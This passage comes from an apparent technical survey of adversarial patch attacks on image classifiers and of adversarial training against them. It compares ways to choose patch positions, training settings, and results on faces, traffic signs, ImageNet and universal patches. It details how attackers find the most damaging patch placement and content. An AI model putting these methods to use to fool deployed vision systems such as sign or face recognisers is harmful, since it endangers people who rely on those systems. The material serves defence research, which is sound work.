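The left-hand factor is the square root of ROA's score. The right-hand factor is at most 127.5√n, where n is the number of values under the grey rectangle, because the rectangle changes each value by at most 127.5. Since n is the same at every position, ranking positions by score also ranks them by an upper limit on the first-order change. As long as the linear estimate holds, the rectangle can cause only a small change at a position with a very low score.

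A high score is weaker evidence, because the change comes close to the limit only if r − x points in nearly the same direction as the gradient, and there is no particular reason to expect that with a grey rectangle. The 100×50 rectangle covers 15,000 values in a colour image. For two unrelated directions in that many dimensions, the sum is typically about 1/√15,000 of the limit, or less than a hundredth.

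The following invented example has two positions, each with two pixel values. The positions have equal scores, but a patch affects them very differently.

| | Position A | Position B |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel values | (250, 40) | (250, 40) |
| Gradient | (−0.001, 0.001) | (0.001, −0.001) |
| Score | 0.000002 | 0.000002 |
| Estimated change in loss from grey | +0.21 | −0.21 |
| Estimated rise from the best possible content | 0.465 | 0.045 |

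At A, the attacker can lower the bright pixel to 0 and raise the dark one to 255. At B, the attacker would have to brighten the bright pixel and darken the dark one to do harm, but both are already close to the ends of the range. The score reflects neither the gradient's sign nor how far a pixel's value can still change.

Squaring favours positions where the gradient is concentrated in a few pixels. A gradient of (0.004, 0, 0, 0) scores higher than (0.002, 0.002, 0.002, 0.001). But if each value can move by 127.5 in the harmful direction, the concentrated gradient can raise the loss by only 0.51 to first order, compared with 0.89 for the spread-out one. A better first-order score for a freely filled patch would be the sum of each |gᵢ| times the distance that pixel can still move in its harmful direction. Computing it takes no extra passes.

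No such correction helps with large changes, because the linear estimate fails there. For example, slightly darkening an eye may have little effect on a face classifier, so the gradient there is small, but covering the eye completely may still change the classifier's answer.

The linear estimate can also mislead when the model is confident. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss contains the factor 1 − q, where q is the probability of the true class. At q = 0.9999, the estimate therefore predicts almost no effect from a patch anywhere, although a patch may well fool the model. This factor alone doesn't change the ranking of positions, because it is the same for every pixel. But rounding can change the ranking when q is so close to 1 that the computer stores it as exactly 1, because the true class's contribution to the gradient then disappears. Using the gradient of the gap between the class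 scores, before the network turns them into probabilities, would avoid this.

The grey trials correct some of these errors within the shortlist, but they can't bring back a position that the score has already excluded.

### Evidence on gradient guidance

Published comparisons disagree on how much gradients help in choosing where to place a patch. *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* (2020) compared patches placed at random with patches placed in the areas that gradients marked as most or least important. The most important areas gave a slight advantage that was not statistically significant. Using the same placement rule when optimising the patch and when testing it mattered more. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025), however, found that placing patches by Grad-CAM heat maps made attacks more successful than placing them in the centre or at random. Grad-CAM uses gradients at a late layer of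 the network to map the areas of an image that support a class.

Both of these tests concern attacks. Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, compared position searches inside training. They worked with PatchCleanser, a defence that covers parts of the image with blank masks. It can certify an image if the classifier gives the right answer under every pair of masks in a fixed set, so the classifier has to learn to cope with masks. Saha and colleagues placed two masks on each training image in one of four ways:

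- at random positions from the set
- over the areas that Grad-CAM marked as most important
- greedily, by trying all nine masks, keeping the one with the highest loss, and then trying the other eight as the second mask
- exhaustively, by trying all 45 distinct combinations

The table gives a ResNet's certified accuracy, in percent, against patches that cover 3% of the image on ImageNet and 2.4% on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

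| Placement in training | Extra forward passes per image | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 45.2 | 72.0 | 43.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 4 | 47.0 | 74.4 | 40.1 |
| Greedy | 17 | 51.6 | 79.4 | 53.4 |
| Exhaustive | 45 | 51.6 | 79.7 | 52.8 |

Measuring the loss worked clearly better than using the heat map, which did worse than random placement on SVHN. Saha and colleagues suspected in advance that the heat map would fall short, because a mask also adds long artificial edges whose effect depends on how they fall across the image. A heat map of the unmasked image can't show that effect. Measuring the loss for every combination gave almost no improvement over the greedy search.

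These results apply only partly to ROA. The blank masks they rely on are also the training inputs, so each trial directly measures a mask's effect. ROA tries positions with a grey rectangle that it fills in only later, so its trials are less direct. ROA's score also differs from Grad-CAM, and ROA follows it with real trials, which the results support keeping.

For larger sets of masks, Saha and colleagues searched from coarse to fine, trying nine large masks and then only the four smaller ones that together cover the worst large one. Two rounds of this search took 26 passes, compared with 71 for a greedy search over all 36 small masks and 666 for every combination. The same approach would suit ROA. On a face, a stride of 20 gives 63 positions for the 100×50 rectangle, and trying the 24 positions around the winner at a stride of 5 brings the total to 87 passes, compared with 875 for a stride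 of 5 throughout. This search would miss a weak spot too narrow to show up on the coarse grid.

### Moving the patch while filling it

Local position search does without the grey stand-in. In the attack that Rao and colleagues designed, the patch starts with random content at a random position, and each step changes both:

1. Run a forward and a backward pass, and update the patch's content as in PGD.
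2. Shift the patch, with its new content, two pixels in a candidate direction and measure the loss there.
3. If a shift raises the loss, move the patch in the direction with the greatest rise. Otherwise leave it in place.

The full version tries all four directions at each step, which takes four extra forward passes. The random version tries one random direction per step, which takes one extra pass. The attack returns the patch that had the highest loss at any step.

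Rao and colleagues report that PGD with the full version of position search takes 5 times as many forward passes as PGD alone, and with the random version twice as many. The difference is smaller if backward passes are counted too. For the 25 steps they used in training, PGD alone takes 50 passes, the random version 75 (1.5 times as many) and the full version 150 (3 times as many).

On small images the full version is no cheaper than an exhaustive search. Rao and colleagues' 8×8 patches have to stay off the centre of a 32×32 image, which leaves only 88 positions at a stride of 2. Trying a grey square at each would take 88 forward passes, while 25 steps of local search in four directions take 100. What the extra passes buy is a test of each position with content that PGD has already begun to optimise. (With a fixed budget on CIFAR-10, Rao and colleagues did better by spending the passes on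 content and leaving the position random.)

The published pseudocode has two weaknesses that are easy to copy into a new implementation. First, it compares the loss after a shift with the loss from before the latest change to the patch's content. That change usually raises the loss by itself, so a shift can look like an improvement even when leaving the patch in place would have given a higher loss. One more forward pass per step, with the new content at the old position, would give the correct loss to compare against. Second, if the best shift would move the patch into the protected centre, the patch stays where it is, even when a shift in another direction would also have raised the loss.

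The method's main limitation is that it is greedy. It never accepts a lower loss on the way to a higher one, so it can stop at a position that is better only than its neighbours. Rao and colleagues ran 1,000 random starts of ten steps each on individual test images and mapped where the patches ended up. Patches could cause an error at nearly every allowed position against an undefended classifier, but only in a few spots against patch-trained classifiers, where many runs ended at positions that caused no error.

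The search gets harder as training succeeds, because a random starting position is less likely to be near one of the remaining weak spots. Repeating the attack partly makes up for this. Rao and colleagues trained for 200 epochs, or passes through the training data, and attacked half of each batch, so the average image was attacked about 100 times, each time from a new position.

### Learning a distribution over positions

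All of these searches start from scratch on every image. A network can instead learn where patches tend to work and propose positions directly. *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack* (GDPA, 2021) trains a generator that outputs both a position and a pattern for each image, and reports attacks 40 to 50 times faster than competing methods. *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2022) uses reinforcement learning to choose both the position and the pattern when the attacker can only query the model.

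Wei, Ruan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Modeling for Location-Aware Adversarial Patches*, argue for learning a distribution of positions rather than a single position per image. They moved a fixed sticker over a grid of positions on each of 100 face photographs and found that the successful positions formed clusters, which were in similar places for face classifiers trained in different ways. Their method, DOPatch, learns a distribution that can cover several clusters at once, but it doesn't optimise the sticker's content.

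DOPatch's network takes an image and outputs the means and standard deviations of five Gaussian distributions over three numbers: the sticker's horizontal position, its vertical position and its rotation. All five have equal weight during training, because learned weights tended to collapse onto one of them. To make the position differentiable, DOPatch treats it as continuous and computes each pixel of the pasted sticker by interpolating between neighbouring pixels. A slight shift then changes the image slightly, and the gradient of the loss can flow back to the means and standard deviations. The network learns to maximise

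average over θ of [ L(θ) − λ log p(θ) ]

where θ here stands for the position and rotation, p is the learned distribution and L(θ) is the loss with the sticker at θ. The average of −log p(θ) is the distribution's entropy, which is larger the more widely it spreads. Without it, the distribution could shrink to a single point. Wei and colleagues set λ to 0.1.

For adversarial training, they update this network and the classifier in turn on each batch:

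1. Compute the five Gaussians for each image.
2. Sample several positions from them, paste the sticker at each, and average the loss.
3. Update the position network to raise that loss while keeping the distribution spread out.
4. Sample positions for the training examples, and update the classifier on the images with stickers together with the clean ones.

With Q samples in the second step, the search requires Q forward and Q backward passes through the classifier per image, plus the position network's computation. This total doesn't grow with the number of possible positions.

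Wei and colleagues tested the training on FaceNet, a face-recognition network, with several attacks that move a sticker without changing its pattern. RHDE is an earlier search that uses only the model's outputs. The two DOPatch attacks start from the learned distribution and use queries to refine either a single position or the distribution itself. The table shows each attack's success rate in percent.

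| Training | RHDE | GDPA | DOPatch, single position | DOPatch, distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 42.2 | 53.0 | 84.3 | 83.0 |
| Stickers at random positions | 21.2 | 19.9 | 59.4 | 31.4 |
| GDPA patches | 11.4 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 15.4 |
| DOPatch | 4.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 6.0 |

DOPatch training gave the lowest attack success rate in three of the four columns, and GDPA training was slightly better in the fourth. Covering several clusters seems to help. With one Gaussian instead of five, RHDE succeeded 12.9% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 5.9% with three or more.

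On a second network, ArcFace, DOPatch training had a smaller advantage over training with randomly placed patches. Random placement cut the distribution attack's success rate from 53.2% to 2.2%, and DOPatch training cut it to 1.4%. The difference was larger against RHDE, which succeeded 12.8% of the time after training with random placement and 7.8% after DOPatch training.

None of these attacks optimised the sticker's content against the trained model, so the results show robustness to the placement of a fixed design. They don't show how the models would do against a much stronger attacker who can also optimise the patch's content with PGD.

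### Choosing a search

The pass counts in the table cover only the choice of position for one image. Those for local search assume 25 PGD steps.

| Method | What it evaluates | What it can miss | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PGD at every position | Every position with its own content; about 2.2 million passes on a face | Only better content that PGD fails to find | To check a cheaper search on a few small images |
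| Exhaustive position search | A grey rectangle at every grid position; 875 passes on a face, 169 on a sign | Positions where only a filled patch does harm, or that lie between grid points | For small images, or when robustness matters more than training time |
| Gradient-guided position search | Gradient sums at every grid position, then grey at the top C; 32 passes on a face, 12 on a sign | Areas with small gradients that matter once covered; separate weak spots if the shortlist clusters | For large images, where exhaustive search would dominate the cost |
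| Local position search, four directions | The patch itself at four neighbouring positions per step; 100 passes | Better positions beyond a dip in the loss | When the best position depends on the content and each image gets many random starts |
| Local position search, one random direction | The patch itself at one neighbouring position per step; 25 passes | The same, and good moves in directions it didn't draw | When four directions cost too much |
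| DOPatch | Q samples from a learned distribution; 2Q passes and a second network | Weak spots outside the learned clusters; the effect of optimised content | When the attacker has a fixed sticker and chooses only its position and rotation |

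## Training a classifier on generated patches

Training on generated patches can make a classifier far more robust to them. In experiments by Rao and colleagues on 32×32 images, this training raised accuracy under a strong patch attack from 0% to 54.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 1.2% to 89.4% on German traffic signs, without lowering clean accuracy. The protection extends to some patch shapes not used in training, but it weakens, sometimes abruptly, against patches much larger than the training patch.

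### The training loop

Whichever position search it uses, training repeats these steps for every batch:

1. Draw a batch of labelled images and apply the usual random crops and flips.
2. Set aside a share of the images, often half, to stay clean.
3. Place a patch on each of the other images by searching for a harmful position against the current weights.
4. Keep the weights fixed and fill each patch by PGD.
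5. Put the clean and patched images back together, with their true labels, and compute the average loss.
6. Update the weights once, discard the patches and draw the next batch.

Local position search merges steps 3 and 4 by moving the patch while filling it. *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack* (GDPA) replaces both steps with a single pass through its generator network. Training alternates between updating the generator to raise the classifier's loss and updating the classifier to lower it.

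### Choosing the settings

The two main sets of experiments used quite different settings. DOA, the defence of Wu and colleagues, trains on their rectangular occlusion attack.

| | DOA, faces | DOA, US traffic signs | Rao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image size | 224×224 | 32×32 | 32×32 |
| Patch size | 100×50 or 70×70 | 10×5 or 7×7 | 8×8 |
| Share of the image | about 10% | about 5% | 6.25% |
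| Allowed positions | anywhere | anywhere | outside the central 10×10 pixels |
| PGD steps | 7 to 50 | 7 to 50 | 25 |
| Clean images in each batch | none | none | half |
| Starting weights | trained classifier | trained classifier | random |
| Length of training | 5 epochs | 5 epochs | 200 epochs |

Rao and colleagues chose 8×8-pixel patches because larger ones hardly raised the attack's success on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier. This choice gives a strong training attack but doesn't account for how large a patch the attacker could use.

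**Steps and step size.** Wu and colleagues paired 7, 20, 30 and 50 PGD steps with step sizes of 32, 16, 8 and 4 on the 0–255 scale. These pairs allow total movements of 224, 320, 240 and 200. A pixel value that starts at mid-grey has to move 127.5 to reach black or white, so every pair can reach either end and still move part of the way back. A patch that starts from random content may need to move a value across the whole range, and 50 steps of 4 would then fall short. Because the number of steps and the step size changed together, we can't tell from the results which mattered.

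Rao and colleagues trained on batches of half clean and half patched images, so the two kinds have equal weight in the loss. They took this mix from adversarial training against norm-bounded perturbations, where it preserves more accuracy on clean images than training on attacked images alone. They didn't vary the share of clean images, so its effect in patch training is unknown.

An 8×8 patch has 625 possible positions on a 32×32 image, and 289 of them overlap the central 10×10 square. Rao and colleagues excluded those 289 because patches over the centre hid too much of the object and significantly reduced accuracy. Their robustness figures therefore don't apply to a patch in the middle of the image, where an attacker putting a sticker on a road sign would probably place it. A defender who expects such an attack should include the central positions in training and keep the patch small enough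 that a person can still recognise the object.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned on 3,178 face images for five epochs, a total of about 16,000 attacked images. Rao and colleagues trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, using 5 million attacked images. Fine-tuning is the natural choice when the dataset is too small to train a large network from scratch, or when the attack requires a lot of computation. Neither group compared the two approaches on the same data.

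### DOA on stop signs

Wu and colleagues tested their sign classifiers on stickers that fill several small rectangles at fixed places on a stop sign. This attack differs from the one used in training, because DOA trains on one rectangle at a time. The table shows percentage accuracy after 1,000 attack iterations, with clean accuracy on the full validation set of 16 sign types in brackets. The undefended model scored 25% under attack and 98.7% on the clean validation set.

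| Training rectangle | Position search | 7 PGD steps | 20 steps | 30 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10×5 | Exhaustive | 71 (96.5) | 85 (95.9) | 82.5 (95.6) | 73.5 (95.9) |
| 10×5 | Gradient-guided | 78 (97.5) | 80.5 (97.1) | 81 (96.8) | 81.5 (96.5) |
| 7×7 | Exhaustive | 85 (94.2) | 79 (92.7) | 90.5 (92.5) | 88.5 (92.9) |
| 7×7 | Gradient-guided | 79.5 (96.5) | 83 (95.5) | 84 (95.8) | 81.5 (95.6) |

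Every DOA model did far better than the undefended one. The best used a 7×7 square, exhaustive search and 30 steps, and reached 90.5%, compared with 84% for gradient-guided search with otherwise identical settings.

The comparison between searches is much less certain, because the test set held only 40 signs. The gap between 90.5% and 84% is 2.6 signs, a fraction that suggests the figures are averages over several runs. If a classifier gets 36 of 40 signs right, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy is about 77% to 96%. Wu and colleagues also picked the best of these settings after seeing the test results, so 90.5% is somewhat optimistic. Across the eight matched pairs, exhaustive search did better in five and gradient-guided search in three. More PGD steps didn't help consistently either.

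The validation set of 1,148 signs gives a clearer result, with gradient-guided search keeping more clean accuracy in all eight pairs. At the settings that gave 90.5% and 84%, the exhaustive model had a clean accuracy of 92.51% (86 errors) and the gradient-guided model 95.82% (48 errors), compared with 98.69% (15 errors) for the undefended model. A system that sees thousands of ordinary signs for every attacked one could easily make more mistakes in total with the more robust model.

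On faces, DOA models trained with 50 PGD steps kept between 97.45% and 98.72% clean accuracy, compared with 98.94% for the undefended model. One plausible reason for the larger loss on signs is that a 7×7 square can hide a digit on a speed-limit sign. Training on such an image teaches the model to predict a label that the visible part of the sign doesn't support.

### Exhaustive search does not always win

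Wu and colleagues also tested the DOA face models on the universal patches they had used against the ℓ∞-trained models. The table gives accuracies in percent. DOA training used 50 PGD steps.

| Training rectangle and search | No patch | 5% of image | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99.30 | 80.69 | 41.21 | 19.41 | 9.76 | 5.75 |
| 100×50, exhaustive | 99.30 | 98.70 | 97.83 | 97.18 | 81.24 | 24.19 |
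| 100×50, gradient-guided | 99.53 | 98.41 | 96.75 | 87.42 | 57.48 | 24.62 |
| 70×70, exhaustive | 99.41 | 98.37 | 97.29 | 96.53 | 63.23 | 44.14 |
| 70×70, gradient-guided | 98.83 | 97.51 | 96.31 | 93.82 | 92.19 | 31.34 |

When the patch covered 20% of the image, exhaustive search did 24 points better than gradient-guided search after training on the long rectangle, but 29 points worse after training on the square.

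The training rectangles had almost the same area, PGD ran for the same number of steps, and clean accuracy differed by less than a percentage point, so none of these explains the results. Exhaustive search can't simply be the better training attack either, since it did much worse with the square. It also isn't much stronger as an attack. *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack* compared the two searches on an undefended face classifier. With patches covering 5% of the image, exhaustive search succeeded 86.0% of the time and gradient-guided search 84.2%. At 10% coverage, both succeeded 99.6% of the time.

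These results can't distinguish between the two remaining explanations, one of which is chance. All four models become much less accurate between 15% and 25% coverage, so a small difference in where the drop begins can produce a very large gap in accuracy at 20%. The order of the two 70×70 models reverses again at 25%, which fits this explanation. At 5% and 10%, where the patch is no larger than in training, exhaustive search leads by about one point or less.

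The other possibility is a real interaction between the search method and the rectangle's shape. A similar pattern appeared when Wu and colleagues tried universal patches on traffic signs. The 7×7 models did better with gradient-guided search at every patch size, while the 10×5 models did better with exhaustive search in nine of ten comparisons. Lower clean accuracy explains only part of the exhaustive 7×7 models' deficit in those tests. Training each model from several random seeds and attacking each with several patches would show whether the interaction is real.

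### Both content and position have to be adversarial

Rao and colleagues trained classifiers on several kinds of patch, which allows a more direct test of what the attack contributes. They used traffic signs from GTSRB, a German dataset with 43 sign types. The attacks used a patch in a fixed position near the top-left corner, patches at random positions, or full local search. An attack counts as successful on an image if any of its 33 restarts caused an error. The table converts the reported error rates to accuracy, in percent.

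| Training patches | CIFAR-10: clean | Fixed corner | Random position | Full search | GTSRB: clean | Fixed corner | Random position | Full search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.3 | 87.5 | 4.6 | 1.2 |
| Random content, random position | 90.9 | 5.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 98.0 | 93.3 | 30.8 | 20.1 |
| PGD, fixed corner | 89.9 | 36.6 | 17.9 | 14.9 | 97.9 | 97.0 | 14.4 | 6.1 |
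| PGD, random position | 90.9 | 49.0 | 39.1 | 36.7 | 97.9 | 96.6 | 88.7 | 83.6 |
| PGD, local search in one direction | 91.3 | 59.6 | 45.8 | 37.2 | 97.6 | 96.9 | 92.4 | 89.6 |
| PGD, full local search | 91.2 | 72.1 | 60.4 | 54.9 | 97.3 | 96.7 | 92.6 | 89.4 |

Training on patches with random content had almost no effect on CIFAR-10. It helps the model cope with a hidden area, but an optimised patch also adds evidence for a wrong class, which random pixels rarely do. An 8×8 colour patch has 192 values. If the loss gradient is equally strong at each value and the patch starts from mid-grey, a rough linear estimate is that the attacker's best content raises the loss by 24 times the typical change from random content. Random content also lowers the loss about half the time.

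Training with patches in a fixed position fails because optimised content appears in only one place during training. On CIFAR-10, the model trained on corner patches classified 36.6% of images correctly with the patch in that corner, but 14.9% when the attack could search for a position. On GTSRB, the same training left accuracy at 6.1%, below the 20.1% from training on patches with random content. The sign usually fills the middle of the picture, so a patch in the corner mostly covers background. Even the undefended model classified 87.5% of images correctly when the attack placed its patch in the corner, so the training patches were rarely difficult.

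Placing optimised patches at random positions fixed most of this on GTSRB, and searching in one direction added another six points. Full search didn't help further on GTSRB, but on CIFAR-10 it raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 36.7% to 54.9%. It also raised accuracy against the fixed corner patch from 49.0% to 72.1%, so the benefit isn't limited to positions that random placement missed. Part of the gain may come from the extra forward passes, since random positions did better on CIFAR-10 at an equal budget.

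Clean error on CIFAR-10 fell from 9.7% to 8.8% with full search. The difference is 90 of 10,000 test images and comes from single training runs, so it is safer to conclude only that patch training did no harm. Rao and colleagues suggest that patched images are different enough from ordinary ones not to interfere with them, and that the patches may act as a regulariser, discouraging the model from relying too much on details of the training set. Patches with random content also lowered the error, to 9.1%, so some of this benefit doesn't require an attack. DOA's accuracy losses on signs show that the benefit isn't guaranteed when patches may cover the object.

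Training on image-specific patches also helped against a universal patch. Rao and colleagues optimised a universal patch towards one CIFAR-10 class. Against this patch, the undefended model had 25.2% accuracy, and the model trained with full search had 90.9%.

### Eyeglass frames, face masks and other shapes

Attackers can choose shapes other than rectangles, so a defence that worked only against rectangles would be of little use. Wu and colleagues found that DOA protected much better against adversarial eyeglass frames than norm-bounded training or smoothing did. The shape of the training rectangle made little difference, provided that PGD ran for enough steps. DOA models also performed well on both faces and signs against a combination of triangles and a circle, a large triangle, and a heart that covered 8% of the face.

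*Generative Dynamic Patch Attack* repeated the eyeglass test with its own DOA models, trained on 70×70 squares. After 300 attack iterations, accuracy was 85.9% for the model trained with exhaustive search, 81.9% for the one trained with gradient-guided search, and 0.0% for an undefended model. A model trained on GDPA's generated patches reached 94.9%, but it trained for 1,000 epochs, whereas Wu and colleagues' recipe takes five, so the longer training may account for some of the improvement.

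DOA protected other face networks much less well. In *FACESEC*, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021) used DOA to retrain five networks to recognise 100 people, and tested each network on one photograph per person. Tong had also worked on DOA. The paper's new attack, which colours a 16×8 grid printed on a cloth face mask, still succeeded more than 70% of the time on four of the five retrained networks.

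The size of the face mask can't fully explain this. DOA reduced the face-mask attack's success on the FaceNet network from 100% to 24%, but protected FaceNet considerably less against eyeglass frames and stickers. VGGFace, the network in Wu and colleagues' experiments, kept more than 70% accuracy against frames and stickers but was very vulnerable to face masks. Success with one network and one accessory is therefore weak evidence that DOA will work for any other combination.

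*RADAP* (2023), which proposes a competing defence for face recognition, reports even lower figures. Its DOA model had a clean accuracy of about 80%. Under one attack, accuracy fell to 12.4% with adversarial glasses and 36.7% with a sticker. Under a second attack, accuracy with glasses was 4.0%. The attacks differ from those of Wu and colleagues, so the gap doesn't show that either result is wrong. Still, the high eyeglass scores on ten people are a poor predictor of how well DOA would work in a larger recognition system.

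### Patches larger than those in training

DOA's face models were trained on rectangles covering about 10% of the image. Their accuracy was between 87% and 97% against patches 1.5 times that size, but between 24% and 44% against patches covering 25% of the image. These larger patches measure 112×112 pixels, so the attacker controls about 2.5 times as many values as in training and also hides more of the face. Testing a plain grey square of the same size would show how much of the loss comes just from hiding part of the face, but Wu and colleagues don't report that test.

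Accuracy declined more steadily on traffic signs. The best DOA model for this task, trained on squares covering 5% of the image, scored 90.68% under a universal patch with 5% coverage, 81.79% at 15% and 58.71% at 25%. The undefended model scored 22.47% at 25% coverage. The universal patches were placed at random, so an attacker who optimised a large patch for each image and chose its position would probably do more damage.

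One remedy is to draw the patch size at random for each batch, up to the largest patch that the attacker could plausibly use. Larger patches are harder to resist even when the training includes them. *TriQDef* (Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique, 2026) used the patch training of Rao and colleagues as a baseline. This training reduced the success rate of 8×8 patches from 88.17% to 40.39%, but reduced the rate for 10×10 patches only from 92.33% to 57.86%, although it included both sizes.

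A patch's success also depended on which network was used to make it. Guesmi and colleagues study quantised networks, which store their weights at low precision to save memory. When they made 8×8 patches on a 4-bit network and applied them to the patch-trained full-precision model, the patches succeeded 62.10% of the time. PGD could in principle have found the same pixel values during training, but the result suggests that it didn't. It also suggests that a model should be tested against patches made on other networks as well as its own before anyone relies on it.

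### ImageNet and vision transformers

Few published studies train ImageNet-scale classifiers on optimised patches. The most direct results come from *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack*, which tested DOA and its own training method against LaVAN, a 2018 attack that optimises a small visible patch. Accuracies are in percent.

| Training | Clean | Patch covering 1% | 2% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 76.6 | 41.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
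| ℓ∞ PGD | 62.4 | 45.4 | 37.8 | 12.0 |
| DOA, gradient-guided | 61.9 | 52.8 | 51.1 | 47.3 |
| DOA, exhaustive | 62.0 | 54.2 | 53.7 | 50.6 |
| GDPA | 62.2 | 58.3 | 56.9 | 53.2 |

Patch training works at this image size, but clean accuracy fell by more than 14 points. The likely cause is the small training set, which had only 10,000 of ImageNet's more than one million images, or ten per class. All four defended models were within half a point of one another on clean images, including the ℓ∞ model, which was not trained on patches. If patches had caused the loss, that model's clean accuracy would probably have differed more from the others'. Zhong and Liu's patch-trained ImageNet-100 classifier lost only 3 points, though it had a tenth as many classes to distinguish.

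The 1% column calls for some caution because elsewhere the same paper reports an 89.2% success rate for LaVAN at that size on an undefended ImageNet model, which is hard to reconcile with 41.4% accuracy. The results for larger patches don't have this problem.

No published work seems to test training vision transformers on patches optimised against the model's current weights. Vision transformers cut an image into a grid of square tiles, often 16×16 pixels, and process the tiles as a sequence. The closest work is *Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers by Reducing Sensitivity To Patch* (2023), which finds the tiles whose corruption harms the model most, corrupts them, and trains the network to produce similar internal features with and without the corruption. It mainly targets natural problems such as noise and blur, and doesn't test an attacker who can fill a region freely.

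Recent defences for transformers mostly use methods other than training on generated patches. *CertMask* (2025) masks parts of the image and fine-tunes its classifiers, including a transformer, with Cutout, which blanks out random squares. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) filters the image, and *STRAP-ViT* (2026) applies random transformations to suspicious tiles without retraining. Newer work on patch training, such as *PBCAT* (2025) and *IPG* (2025), concentrates on object detectors.

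Transformers need some defence against patches. In *Vision Transformers*, Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025) attacked four transformers fine-tuned to decide whether a picture shows a person, and made them miss between 40.04% and 99.97% of the people. The patches were 30% to 60% of the image size, so they may have worked partly by hiding the person. The least vulnerable model had the same design as one that missed 66.40%, but was trained on a larger version of ImageNet, so more training data may help. Anyone who wants a patch-robust transformer today would have to adapt the training loop from convolutional networks and measure the results themselves.

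## Training against one patch that works on many images

A printed patch usually has to work on many images, so the obvious defence is to train on universal patches, but computing a good one for every batch takes too long. Training on patches that are faster to compute often produces models that resist few patches other than those used in training. Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, instead stored 1,000 patches and improved them throughout training. Their model kept 53% accuracy under the strongest of several attacks, compared with 9% for the best earlier method they tested.

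### Why a universal patch is harder to train against

The image-specific and universal attackers maximise the same loss, but in a different order:

- image-specific: average over images of [ maximum over patches of the loss ]
- universal: maximum over patches of [ average over images and positions of the loss ]

Suppose that patch A causes losses of 4.0 and 0.2 on two images, and patch B causes 0.2 and 3.0 (invented figures). The image-specific attacker uses A on the first image and B on the second, for an average loss of 3.5. The universal attacker must use one patch on both images, and the better choice, A, averages 2.1.

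The loss from a universal perturbation can never exceed the loss from image-specific ones. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018) therefore conclude in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* that image-specific training with a strong enough attack also lowers an upper bound on the universal loss. But this trains the model to resist stronger attacks than a universal attacker could make, which can reduce clean accuracy.

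A universal patch takes a lot of computation to optimise because the loss is averaged over the data. In their tests, Metzen and colleagues optimised each patch for 2,500 steps on batches of 64 images, which takes 160,000 forward passes and as many backward passes. Running five PGD steps on each image in a training batch of 128 takes 640 of each, 250 times fewer.

Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so one image with a very high loss can dominate the average. A patch that causes losses of 8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 on four images has a higher average (2.1) than one that causes 1.5 on all four, even though the first fools the model on only one image and the second may fool it on all of them. Mummadi and colleagues therefore cap each image's loss at −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. The averages then become 0.5 and 1.5, so the second patch scores higher.

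Like any other attack, a universal patch becomes less effective as training changes the classifier's weights. In *Vax-a-Net*, Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse (2020) alternated between training ImageNet classifiers and training a generator network that turns random noise and a target class into a patch. They attacked a trained VGG classifier with patches covering 10% of the image. It classified 64.2% of images correctly with patches optimised against the original classifier, but only 41.0% with patches optimised against the trained one. At 25% coverage, the figures were 49.5% and 14.7%. Training had removed many of the original weaknesses, but patches optimised against the trained classifier exploited others.

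### Training on a stored set

The simplest shortcut is to compute some patches in advance and paste them into the training images. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) reported an early test of this idea, using ten norm-bounded perturbations instead of patches. After five epochs of fine-tuning, a newly computed perturbation changed the classifier's answer on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7%. The rate was 80.0% after a second round with ten new perturbations computed for the fine-tuned network, so the second round brought no further gain.

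Pérolat, Malinowski and colleagues (2018), in *Playing the Game of Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, trained against a growing set of perturbations. They used fictitious play, a method from game theory in which each player responds to all of the opponent's past moves instead of only the latest. In their patch experiments, they repeatedly trained the classifier, computed one new patch against it and added that patch to the set. On both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, this improved accuracy against the newest patch, measured before the classifier had trained on it. But they computed a new patch only once every 5,000 classifier updates.

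*IPG* gives the clearest evidence of overfitting to stored patches. It trained a YOLOv5 object detector, which draws a box around each object it finds and names its class, on 50 stored patches, with clean images making up half of the data. The table shows the share of objects the detector missed.

| What covers part of the image | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 52.5% | 17.8% |
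| The patches used in training | 62.1% | 16.2% |
| New patches optimised against the trained detector | – | 58.8% |

Nearly all of the improvement disappeared on new patches. The detector had learned to cope with noise and the 50 training patches, but not with optimised patches in general. Its average precision (a score that falls with both missed objects and false detections) was 0.755 on the training patches, well above its 0.468 on clean images. Testing only on those patches would have made the defence look far better than it was. The score may have been so high because the detector had learned to use a familiar patch as a cue that an object was present.

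A larger store would help only if the patches were varied and quick to compute. *IPG* cut the computing time per patch from 49.4 hours with the conventional method to about 4.5 hours, which is still far too slow to keep up with the changing weights during training.

### Updating one patch alongside the model

Universal adversarial training (UAT) keeps a single perturbation and never finishes optimising it. For each batch, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, do the following:

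1. Add the current perturbation to every image and update the weights.
2. Compute the gradient of the average loss with respect to the perturbation.
3. Take one step in the direction of its sign, clip the result to the allowed range and keep it for the next batch.

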